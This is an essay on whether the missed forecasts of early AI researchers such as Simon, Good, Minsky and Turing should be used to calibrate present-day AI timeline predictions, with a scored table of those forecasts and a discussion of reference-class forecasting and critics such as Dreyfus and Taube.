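# Can early AI forecasts and their failures calibrate present-day predictions of AI progress?

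## What would it mean to calibrate today's AI forecasts on old ones?

An AI timeline forecast is a prediction of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, or of the probability that it will do so by a given date. People ask most often about human-level AI, which here means a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can do. In the 1950s and 1960s, several founders of the field expected such machines within a few decades, but they did not arrive in that time. In late 2026, forecasters are again predicting dates, many of them in the near future. People who discuss whether the old failures make the new forecasts less credible tend to make one of two short arguments, which lead to opposite conclusions.

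Sceptics argue that AI experts have always been too optimistic, so we should discount their forecasts now. Muehlhauser (2016) had encountered this view and set out to check it by studying early AI predictions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The view has plenty of defenders today. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls projections of imminent human-level AI "widely off the mark". *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay in the British magazine Prospect from autumn 2026, recalls the founders' missed dates and complains that the public still assumes the people who build AI must know best.

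AI forecasters have not always been overoptimistic. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, found that computer scientists surveyed in 1972 were fairly cautious. Almost three quarters of their predictions were for dates so far ahead that they had not yet been proved wrong in 2015. More recently, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most groups had expected too little progress.

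The opposing argument is that the past is no guide because today's systems run on vastly more computing power. Muehlhauser notes that an ordinary smartphone of the 2010s is 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704, a computer whose potential for intelligence leading researchers were debating in 1961. In 2019, the computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a general lesson from such growth, which he called the Bitter Lesson. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* summarizes it as the claim that general-purpose learning on ever more data and computing power beats attempts to program intelligence by hand. If that's right, the early researchers mostly had the wrong method and lacked the machines for the right one, so their failure tells us little about people who have both.

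But more compute doesn't necessarily make forecasters better at predicting dates. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* based its forecast on the growth of compute and centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* accepts the report's premises but puts its conclusion about twenty years too late. Not everyone who thinks this time is different relies on compute, either. *Beyond the AI hype*, a primer for policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations in early 2025, bases its case more on the use of AI to develop better AI and on how readily one system adapts to many tasks.

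### A builder's quotes

A builder who quotes ten weeks for a kitchen extension is making a forecast. If the builder's jobs always take twice as long as quoted, the quotes have a bias, which is a consistent error in one direction. A customer who knows about the bias can still plan by doubling every quote.

Calibration is how well stated confidence matches results. Suppose the builder says of each of ten jobs, "I'm 80% sure I'll finish by this date." A well-calibrated builder finishes about eight of them on time, and one who finishes three is badly overconfident. More loosely, calibrating a forecast on a record also means adjusting it in light of that record, as the customer does by doubling the builder's estimate.

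Adjusting a forecast requires a reference class, the set of past cases to compare the new one with. For the extension, it could be the builder's last twenty jobs, only the kitchens among them, or every kitchen extension in town. Each set may give a different correction, and there is no way to calculate which set is right.

The standard account of how to use such a class comes from the planning of roads and railways. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) contrasts an inside view, based on the details of the project at hand, with an outside view, based on what happened to similar projects. To take the outside view, a forecaster chooses the class, works out how its outcomes were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution.

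Flyvbjerg illustrates it with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once joined a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team's members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years, and rated this team slightly below average. The team continued anyway and finished eight years later.

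The curriculum expert could remember projects that ended, but nobody has a list of earlier human-level AI projects that reached their goal. The old forecasts therefore establish only a minimum for the error. Someone who said "twenty years" in 1960 was clearly wrong by the end of 1980, but we can't calculate a ratio like the builder's "twice as long" without a known completion date.

There are also many reference classes to choose from. One could use old predictions of human-level AI, which gave dates that were too early, or forecasts of AI progress over the past two years, which mostly gave dates that were too late. A sceptic can choose a much broader class, as Williams (2026) does under the heading of default scepticism in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. Because sudden transformations of the whole world are rare, this argument treats any prediction of one as very unlikely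 from the start.

Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a good reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. These limits leave room for the compute argument. But planners of ordinary projects also believe that theirs is special, and *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) lists this "uniqueness bias" among the causes of bad estimates. So a large difference between 1960 and 2026 isn't enough by itself to rule out the comparison. Anyone who appeals to compute has to show that the old forecasts failed because compute was scarce, and that having plenty now makes the remaining path easier to predict.

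### Three corrections

If the record of old forecasts does count, a reader could respond to a new forecast in at least three ways: by moving the date, widening the range around it, or ignoring the forecaster.

Moving a forecast's date makes sense if forecasts have a consistent bias. Britain's Department for Transport makes a similar correction to budgets, using the cost overruns of completed projects to set a percentage that it adds to each new estimate. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), if the funder accepts an even chance of overrunning, the department adds 15% for a road scheme and 40% for a rail scheme. The AI equivalent would be to replace a forecast of 2030 with a later year. It is hard to say how much later, because the record has no finished cases from which to calculate the percentage.

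Widening the range of a forecast suits errors that scatter. If a builder's jobs take anywhere from half to three times the quoted time, there may be no single multiplier worth applying, and the better correction is a wider range of possible dates. Project researchers disagree about how much of the error in project estimates is bias and how much is scatter. Cantarelli and colleagues report that one group of critics attributes overruns mainly to complexity, uncertainty and the limits of human foresight, and holds that estimators can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

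Moving a forecast later reassures people who worry about powerful AI, but widening its range does not, because a wider range makes both very early and very late arrival more likely. Someone who cites sixty years of bad AI forecasts as proof that nobody can predict the field has given a reason to widen the range, so they can't use the same record to rule out powerful AI in the next three years.

Ignoring the forecaster is the right response if the forecasts carry no information. Armstrong and Sotala came close to this conclusion in 2012, using a database of 95 timeline predictions. They reported that experts contradicted each other considerably and that expert and non-expert predictions looked the same. The research group AI Impacts was more hopeful. Its *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) mentions errors in the analysis behind the comparison with non-experts, and adds that the disagreement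 means many individual predictions must be wrong, but the collection as a whole could still be useful.

Feedback and incentives also help in guessing whose forecasts deserve attention. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* distinguishes self-deception, which is common where people get little feedback, from deliberate deception, which is common where they gain from an optimistic estimate. Weather forecasters learn within a day whether they were right, and they have no reason to lie. Rail planners compete for discretionary grants, which gives them a reason to be optimistic. In a study of 234 transport projects, deliberately slanted forecasts were a main stated cause of inaccurate traffic predictions in 25% of the rail projects and in none of the road projects.

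Early AI researchers were in the rail planners' position, or a worse one. Feedback on a prediction of human-level AI takes decades to arrive. Researchers also had an incentive to be optimistic. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the field's health depended on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was close. Staff of AI companies today have an obvious commercial interest, which is a reason to check their claims but doesn't show that the claims are false. Todd found company leaders only slightly too optimistic, since events they expected in six months took six to eighteen.

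In practice the three corrections blend. Flyvbjerg describes the statistical version as moving the forecaster's best guess toward the reference class's average and widening the range toward that of the class. The less the forecaster's past guesses tracked outcomes, the further the guess should move. Ignoring the forecaster is the extreme case, in which the class average replaces the guess entirely. A reader who does that still has to choose a reference class.

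### Symbols, networks and the dates

The old forecasts and the new ones concern different kinds of machine. In symbolic AI, which most of the early leaders favoured, programmers write explicit rules that the computer applies to symbols standing for words, objects or chess moves. A neural network consists of many simple connected units, and nobody writes its rules. Training on examples adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs improve. In an excerpt from *The God Test*, Wright (2026) recalls the earlier assumption that engineers would have to build the link between words and meanings into the machine. Today's language models instead pick up meaning while learning to predict the next word, starting without anything like a dictionary.

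The field took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, working in a university laboratory with US Navy funding, presented the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to recognise patterns. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such simple networks cannot do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill, in a report to Britain's Science Research Council, opposed public funding for the more ambitious kind of AI research.

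Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, symbolic programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. Muehlhauser quotes a standard textbook's estimate that the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. The boom then collapsed, and historians agree that an "AI winter" followed, a period of reduced funding and interest. Many accounts also describe an earlier winter in the 1970s, but Haigh disputes it in a column in Communications of the ACM. Neural networks came back in 2012, when a network with many layers won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Deep learning, the training of such networks, has led the field since.

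AI has progressed very fast lately. Williams reports that the length of software task the best systems complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs, has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest to forecast world events, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In November a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

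### Has it arrived? The trouble with scoring

There is no point at which everyone would agree that human-level AI had arrived, so nobody can say how wrong a forecast of it was.

Part of the trouble is that researchers define human-level AI differently. AI Impacts compares two who answered the same interviewer's question about machines "roughly as good as humans". Pei Wang took it to mean a system that processes information on roughly the same principles as a person, whatever its abilities. Nils Nilsson took it to be asking when AI could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people do. A machine could meet either definition without meeting the other. The newer term artificial general intelligence (AGI) has not fixed this. The essay in Prospect argues that the usual definitions describe human intelligence arbitrarily, because they pick out abilities that are measurable and commercially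 useful and leave out empathy.

"Predict" is also ambiguous. AI Impacts points out that one person may give the year by which human-level AI is more likely than not, while another gives the year by which it is almost certain. If both answer 2040, a table that lists only the years makes them appear to agree. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found the same problem well beyond AI, with people often stating long-range forecasts too imprecisely for anyone to judge them later.

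Substituting a concrete test helps only if the test measures the right thing. Early researchers treated chess as a good sign of human-like intelligence, but IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could do nothing else. Still, forecasts of narrow milestones are easy to score. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, on the level of the Riemann hypothesis, in about 2054. That forecast was about 28 years too late. It doesn't follow that the same researchers' forecasts of human-level AI are 28 years too late, because human-level AI requires much more than mathematics.

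Opinion about current systems is just as divided. The Astral Codex Ten essay puts the current range of AGI forecasts at the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming mostly from people who expect today's methods to fail. Williams describes a camp that expects machines to far surpass the best humans within a few years, but sympathises with sceptics who expect slower, more uneven progress in the same direction.

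Some of that dispute is about which prediction to score. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, separates the forecast that AI will improve very fast from the forecast that it will transform the world. He argues that people who made the first forecast have been right, but that the growth and job losses the second implies have not yet appeared. Someone who made both forecasts therefore has a good or poor record depending on which one the scorer counts.

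## What did the optimists and sceptics of 1950 to 1973 predict, and who was right?

The early forecasts also need scoring claim by claim, because a single speech from the 1950s could contain a chess prediction with a ten-year deadline and a remark about human-level machines with no deadline. The famous forecasts come from about half a dozen people. Later writers have often exaggerated or misdated these forecasts, and one supposed forecaster denied saying the words.

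### Turing's five-minute test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that by about 2000, computers would fool an average interrogator at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning.

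Machines took up to 25 years longer than Turing predicted to reach his 30% threshold. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran five-minute tests of this kind. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular character. Since that is far above 30%, an earlier model may well have reached the threshold first. The threshold was also fairly low, since judges in the same experiment chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, over the real person 23% of the time. Turing's forecast was about convincing small talk, so it is little help in judging when machines would match the rest of human ability.

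### Four predictions for 1967

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted much faster progress. Simon taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, and Newell worked for the RAND Corporation, a research body that supported the US Air Force. With the programmer Clifford Shaw, they had written a program that proved theorems in logic. In November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, Simon gave a speech that he and Newell had prepared together.

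Operations research applies mathematics to running organisations. Its tools worked only on well-structured problems, where someone could write down a procedure guaranteed to give an answer. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the printed version of the speech, argued that computers could now take on messier problems by using heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing a result.

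Simon then made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs.

The chess prediction took forty years to come true instead of ten, when Deep Blue won in 1997. The date for the theorem depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. If that result counts, the prediction came true 29 years late. Someone who finds it too minor would put the date later still.

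The music prediction has no agreed date of fulfilment, because Simon and Newell didn't say which critics had to approve, or how many. Psychologists write some theories as programs, but most psychological theories never took that form. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) still counted only the chess prediction as fulfilled.

Simon made a much larger claim in the same speech, saying that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). In a "visible future", they would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds. Simon was predicting human-level AI in this report's sense, but he gave no date. Muehlhauser infers from the ten-year predictions around this one that Simon was thinking of the next few decades.

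Some contemporaries objected at once. In March 1958 Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, wrote to the journal with advice for anyone who wanted to become an honoured prophet: "Never make negative predictions." In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) took Bellman to be calling their forecasts "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered each charge. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess player who had seen the articles on the RAND chess program behind the forecast and recalled laughing "because I knew too much about chess".

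Simon never gave up the predictions. In the email exchange *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), a year after Deep Blue's victory, the computer scientist William Rapaport asked him for a reference for the chess forecast. Simon supplied it, called all four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology", and wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons.

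Forecasters' assessments of their own predictions deserve little weight here. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) recommends judging a prediction only as its author first wrote it, because people tend to remember their forecasts as better than they were. In one of its case studies, volunteers checked the predictions in Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The results were surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's own scoring was very inaccurate.

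### Good's moving date and Minsky's generation

The British mathematician I. J. Good was unusual in leaving a series of dated forecasts. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM's research centre, Good (1959) guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years (1972 to 1989). His estimate assumed that such a machine would be built within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He expected that people could then have the machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" of progress would follow.

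In 1962 Good named a single year, 1978, and a price of 10 to the power of 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only a million or so of them in human form, so Good thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine with a baby's intelligence to cost many times more than the lizard machine, and one with the baby Newton's intelligence to cost only a small percentage more than that. He thought people could then educate this last machine and ask it to design its successor.

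Good's argument has held up better than his predicted date. He saw that a lizard may be harder to build than a program that plays draughts, even though a lizard can't play. Roboticists later made the same point, known as Moravec's paradox, that computers need far more computation to perceive and move than to reason formally.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) considered a more ambitious target, a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, and thought it "more probable than not" that one would be built before the end of the twentieth century. He believed that human survival depended on building such a machine early, which may have made an early date attractive to him. By 1970 his estimate was about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

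In the eleven years from 1959 to 1970, Good postponed his central date by fifteen years, from 1979 to 1994. Some of that change may reflect the more demanding target. He did at least revise his dates and keep a range around them, but the last range ended in 2004.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was vaguer. In 1961, aged 33, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He died in 2016 without seeing this happen, but the statement can't be called false because he said only that it "may" happen. In 1967 he was more definite, writing that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

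If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline for Minsky's forecast fell between 1992 and 1997. Computers of that time could play superb chess but couldn't hold a sensible conversation. On a generous reading, the forecast is coming true now, about thirty years late, with AI that converses, writes software and proves theorems.

### Two disputed quotations

Minsky may not have made the most extreme forecast attributed to him. In November 1970, Life magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot in California. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person, and that it would be a genius within months after that.

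Minsky vehemently denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gathered other reasons to distrust the article. Darrach misspelled the robot's name as "Shaky" and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach also wrote that the robot could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, though it could barely manage a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, recalled that the team was changing computers throughout the visit and never demonstrated anything.

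None of this proves that Minsky didn't say the words. He later claimed to have shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system was four to four hundred years away, but the earliest evidence Muehlhauser found of this dates from 1981. It seems fair to leave out the Life quotation when judging Minsky's forecasts. His 1967 forecast, whose wording nobody disputes, already shows that he was overoptimistic.

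In his best-known line, Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". One web list, *Overly optimistic AI claims*, dates the line to 1965, which would move the deadline from 1980 to 1985. Muehlhauser, who traces it to 1960, doubts that Simon was clearly predicting anything like human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, face-to-face service, and some kinds of non-routine problem solving.

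Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, also stresses this gentler side. An editor had asked Simon whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985, and Langlois, an economist, thinks Simon's answer holds up remarkably well. Haigh, in *Communications of the ACM*, quotes much stronger statements that Simon made in the same year as that answer. He expected it to be technically possible to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations" within "much less than 25 years", and he expected machines to duplicate the brain's problem-solving abilities "within the next decade".

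The text supports the stronger reading, because comparative advantage does not depend on who is able to do a job. Langlois explains the principle with two office workers. If one is better than the other at both management and secretarial work, it may still make sense to leave the secretarial work to the weaker one so that the stronger one can concentrate on managing. Similarly, people could keep many jobs in an economy where machines were able to do all of them.

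Simon made separate claims about technology and economics. In a sentence beginning "Technologically", he said that machines would be capable of any work, and in the next, beginning "Economically", he said where people would still be worth employing. The qualifications that Muehlhauser noticed all belong to the economic claim and don't limit the technological one.

Langlois also quotes Simon's statement that man "has retained" his greatest advantage as a flexible, general-purpose problem solver. This sounds cautious, but it describes 1960 rather than 1985. Muehlhauser's reading is still somewhat plausible, since a person who expected machines to equal people at everything might not have singled out non-routine problem solving as a human strength. Simon's forecast of employment was certainly milder than his reputation suggests. He expected more "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (mahouts are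 elephant drivers) and fewer scientists and executives. But his forecast of what machines would be able to do by 1980 was as wrong as people say.

### The cautious forecasters

Several people close to the field were more cautious. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who later directed the Pentagon office that paid for much of American AI research, expected machines to eventually "outdo the human brain in most of the functions". His 1960 paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis* was about how people and computers could work closely together until then. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines wouldn't do much thinking of military value on their own before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop this cooperation and fifteen years to use it, but added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

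Counting from 1965, that range runs from 1975 to 2465, so Licklider could hardly have been wrong, which makes the range nearly useless as a forecast. It still worked well as a basis for spending money, because interactive computing would be useful whichever date proved right. Haigh credits the office with early support for computer graphics, time-sharing (which let many people use one computer at once) and the network that became the internet.

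McCarthy gave an equally wide range in 1977, when he told a reporter that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". He wanted "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. The remark doesn't show that he was an early sceptic. Muehlhauser found no earlier source for it, and the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. McCarthy probably became cautious because he watched that plan fail.

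Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made riskier predictions that proved more accurate. At a panel discussion in 1961 he said that computers were good at long calculations but poor at pattern recognition, judgement and insight. He suspected that these abilities required a computer organised differently, in which no single component had a simple job and groups of components performed each function together. He didn't know how to design one and thought it might be very hard to invent.

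That fairly describes the neural networks that now do these things, although they run on digital chips. In 1963 Shannon called the brain-inspired approach important but expected no spectacular results "within the next decade or two". Simulated networks had at most a few thousand neurons, while he estimated that the brain had ten billion, and even with enough components nobody would have known how to connect them. The spectacular result came in 2012. Frank Rosenblatt's promises for the perceptron contrast sharply with Shannon's forecast.

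Shannon compared AI research in general to prospecting for oil, with "many dry holes, a few gushers, but mostly unfinished drilling". He was more hopeful about heuristic programming, from which he expected remarkable advances in ten to twenty years. That forecast was less accurate, though the expert systems of the early 1980s arrived roughly on time. He thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they came at all. He also warned that forecasts tend to be too conservative, since people extrapolate in straight lines and can't foresee sudden changes in science.

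The table below scores these forecasts as of December 2026. For predicted events that have not happened, the error is the time since the deadline or the end of the forecaster's range.

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: computers fool 30% of judges for five minutes | About 2000 | Happened by 2025 | Up to 25 years |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer is chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 | 30 years |
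| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | 1996 at the earliest, depending on "important" | At least 29 years |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: critics accept computer music | 1967 | No agreed test | Impossible to score |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: most psychological theories are programs | 1967 | Has not happened | At least 59 years |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any human work | 1980 | Has not happened | At least 46 years |
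| Good, 1959: useful artificial brain, then an explosion | 1972 to 1989 | No explosion of the kind he described | At least 37 years |
| Good, 1962: the same, by way of a lizard | 1978 | Has not happened | At least 48 years |
| Good, mid-1960s: ultraintelligent machine more likely than not | 2000 | Has not happened | At least 26 years |
| Good, 1970: ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Has not happened | At least 22 years |
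| Minsky, 1961: machines may surpass us in our lifetime | 2016, when he died | Did not happen | None, because of "may" |
| Minsky, 1967: few areas of intellect left to people | About 1992 to 1997 | Arguably happening now | About 30 years or more |
| Licklider, 1960: symbiosis lasts 10 to 500 years | 1975 to 2465 | Still open | None so far |
| Shannon, 1963: no spectacular neural results for a decade or two | 1973 to 1983 | None until 2012 | None |
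| McCarthy, 1977: AI in 5 to 500 years | 1982 to 2477 | Still open | None so far |

Every optimistic AI forecast with a clear deadline and test was too early, mostly by decades. This wasn't true of computing in general. Haigh notes that overoptimistic technical predictions from the same era about graphics, databases and communication by computer eventually came true, and that reality exceeded them.

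The list probably makes the field look more optimistic than it was. Most early AI publications gave no date for human-level machines, and Muehlhauser suspects that doubters had less reason to publish one. The computer scientists surveyed in 1972 expected such machines later than Simon did.

### What Dreyfus got right

The most important critic was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher from outside the field. He wrote the report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for RAND in 1965 and later expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do*. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, which made them less willing to listen to him.

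Dreyfus mainly attacked the assumption behind symbolic AI that thinking consists of applying explicit rules to symbols. He argued that people mostly don't think this way. They recognise objects through unconscious processes and use context to work out what an ambiguous sentence means. Anyone who hears "she put the glasses on the table and filled them" knows the glasses are for drinking. A programmer can write a rule for that sentence, but then needs more rules to determine when the first one applies, and it isn't clear where the list would end.

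He also saw a pattern in the field's history, in which an early success led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties, and finally to disappointment. Critics call the mistake that starts this cycle the first-step fallacy. A 1982 Fortune article, which Muehlhauser quotes, defines it as assuming that "success with a simple system is the first step to a practical, intelligent machine".

Chess shows why the assumption can fail. If a player has about 30 legal moves in each position, a program that examines every sequence of two moves has to check 900 sequences. For four moves the number is 810,000, and for six it is 729 million. Because of this growth, known as the combinatorial explosion, a program that easily searches two moves ahead may be far from able to search six, and a faster computer can search only slightly deeper.

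In the 1970s AI researchers learned that the trouble went well beyond games. According to Haigh, they applied the new mathematics of computational difficulty to planning, learning and reasoning, and found that the key problems seemed to be "NP-complete (or worse)". Nobody knew a method that was sure to stay fast as these problems grew.

Even a correct forecast of when a computer would beat the world chess champion would have misled anyone who took chess as a sign of general intelligence, because Deep Blue won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions.

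Muehlhauser had expected to agree with the historians who found Dreyfus badly misinformed, but after reading Dreyfus's 1965 report he judged its criticisms of 1960s methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". Later events support his judgment. Symbolic programs stalled on ordinary language, context and recognition, and during the 1970s many researchers turned from general problem solvers to programs for narrow specialities. The systems that later handled language well learned from examples instead of following written rules.

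Armstrong and colleagues reach a similar verdict and are especially impressed by what Dreyfus wrote about ambiguity. They also show where he went too far. He distrusted heuristics, which turned out to be useful. He thought computers might be near the limit of what they could do, and concluded that researchers could do nothing "directly towards building machines which can be intelligent". In the long run, he said, they would have to think about "non-digital automata".

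By 2014 digital computers could beat anyone at chess, produce understandable translations of most passages and win the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Language models, which also run on digital hardware, have since gone much further. Muehlhauser partly defends Dreyfus, arguing that when he wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", he meant one programmed with symbolic rules, as other parts of the 1965 report make clear. Armstrong and colleagues reply that the report strongly suggests a limit to AI progress as such, and they disregard Dreyfus's later statement that he had never called AI achievements impossible. Both readings have some basis in the report. Dreyfus was right about the limits of symbolic rules but wrong about those of digital computers, and he didn't distinguish the two carefully enough.

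Commenters on *AI prediction case study 2 Dreyfus's artificial alchemy*, an online version of that case study, doubted that Dreyfus deserves credit as a forecaster. They objected that he always predicted failure, so he was bound to be right whenever AI disappointed. A reader of the preprint that Armstrong posted online added that writers study Dreyfus because he turned out to be partly right, and forget the outsiders who were wrong.

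The complaint about constant pessimism isn't decisive, because Dreyfus did more than predict failure. He named the tasks that would cause trouble and explained why, and programs then failed at those tasks for something like those reasons. The worry about selection is harder to answer. Because of it, his success can't show that outsiders in general forecast well, and Armstrong and colleagues agree that outsiders usually don't.

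### Taube and the argument from Gödel

The librarian Mortimer Taube published a book against AI in 1961, four years before Dreyfus's report. Muehlhauser stopped reading it after four chapters. Taube's first argument relied on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Taube concluded that a machine can't be intelligent because it follows formal rules.

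The obvious reply is that human brains are intelligent without violating Gödel's theorem, so a machine might be too. Muehlhauser could not find an answer to this in the book. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a similar argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas tacitly assumes a computer is a perfect logician that instantly proves everything its rules allow. Real programs, like real people, don't reason this way. Armstrong and colleagues think the argument supports, at most, the much weaker forecast that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI.

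Taube's second argument was closer to the truth. He said that translation needs intuition because words in one language don't correspond one-to-one with words in another. Shannon made a related point in 1963, writing that first-rate translation would require some primitive notion of meaning. In 1966 a US government advisory committee found that there was no machine translation of general scientific text, "and none is in immediate prospect".

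Taube was right that translation would be hard. But he gave hardly any reason to think a computer could never have something like intuition, apart from appealing to Gödel again. He also seemed to argue that machines can't learn, though he admitted that some programs already learned to play draughts.

Minsky and Papert later criticised simple neural networks, and Lighthill criticised ambitious AI research. Their criticisms carried more weight than Taube's because the three were eminent scientists.

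### Could a reader at the time have told the difference?

Anyone who judged the early forecasts by the forecasters' credentials would have trusted the wrong ones. In 1955 McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM wrote the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop. They thought ten carefully chosen people could make "a significant advance" over one summer on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. Rochester had designed IBM's first mass-produced computer, and the others had done important work on computing or the theory of thought.

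Armstrong and colleagues find the proposal sensible even now. It divided the problem into parts, acknowledged that exhaustive search was inefficient, and pointed to earlier successes. The researchers had a long record of turning complicated problems into simple models that worked, and presumably expected to do the same with intelligence. Computers were already doing mathematics that only highly skilled people had managed before, so nobody had much reason to think that understanding English would be harder. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that, on the evidence of 1955, this would have seemed the most reliable forecast available, and much more reliable than Dreyfus's report of ten years later.

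There were still reasons to doubt the proposal. Philosophers had long pointed out how complicated the mind is. Rochester's computer, the IBM 701, had about nine kilobytes of memory (73,728 bits), so anyone who expected intelligence from such a machine had to assume that most of the brain's activity was waste. Armstrong and colleagues think the proposal should have expressed more uncertainty about which tasks would turn out to be hard, though they don't think these points refuted it in 1955.

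Muehlhauser tried to estimate how well he would have judged AI progress at the time. With fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he thinks he might well have shared their optimism. With more than 40 hours and a serious attempt to estimate the pace of progress, his views would probably have been closer to Shannon's, particularly after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus. He admits that he can't know, since he read everything with fifty years of hindsight. A reader in 1960 also didn't have the later research on how poorly experts forecast, and lived at a time when governments took long-range forecasting very seriously.

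At least one person did this without hindsight. John Pierce, an executive director of research at Bell Labs, began his lecture at the 1961 panel by admitting he was no expert on computers, then described the limits of the AI programs of the time. McCarthy told him that his picture was out of date and ignored how fast things were changing. Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM machine, with the right program, could read printed letters faster than a person. Pierce answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?", and neither man gave him a date that changed his mind.

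Pierce's question was a good test of the optimists, and readers could test the critics in a similar way by asking whether an argument against AI also ruled out something that already existed. Taube's use of Gödel seemed to rule out intelligent brains, and his doubts about learning conflicted with the draughts programs he himself described. Dreyfus's objections passed this test if readers applied them only to rule-based programs. Readers could also ask someone who knew the task, like the laughing chess player, whether the existing program was close to doing it.

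Such checks could have led a careful reader to reject Simon's ten-year forecast, but they offered little help in choosing a better number. Shannon thought the neural approach needed more than a decade or two, and Dreyfus thought chess programs had a long way to go, but a reader could not have worked out the actual dates, 2012 and 1997 respectively, from what they wrote.

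## What do collections of past AI predictions show?

Half a dozen famous forecasters are a poor guide to how well AI forecasters do in general. Judging that requires collecting obscure forecasts as well as famous ones.

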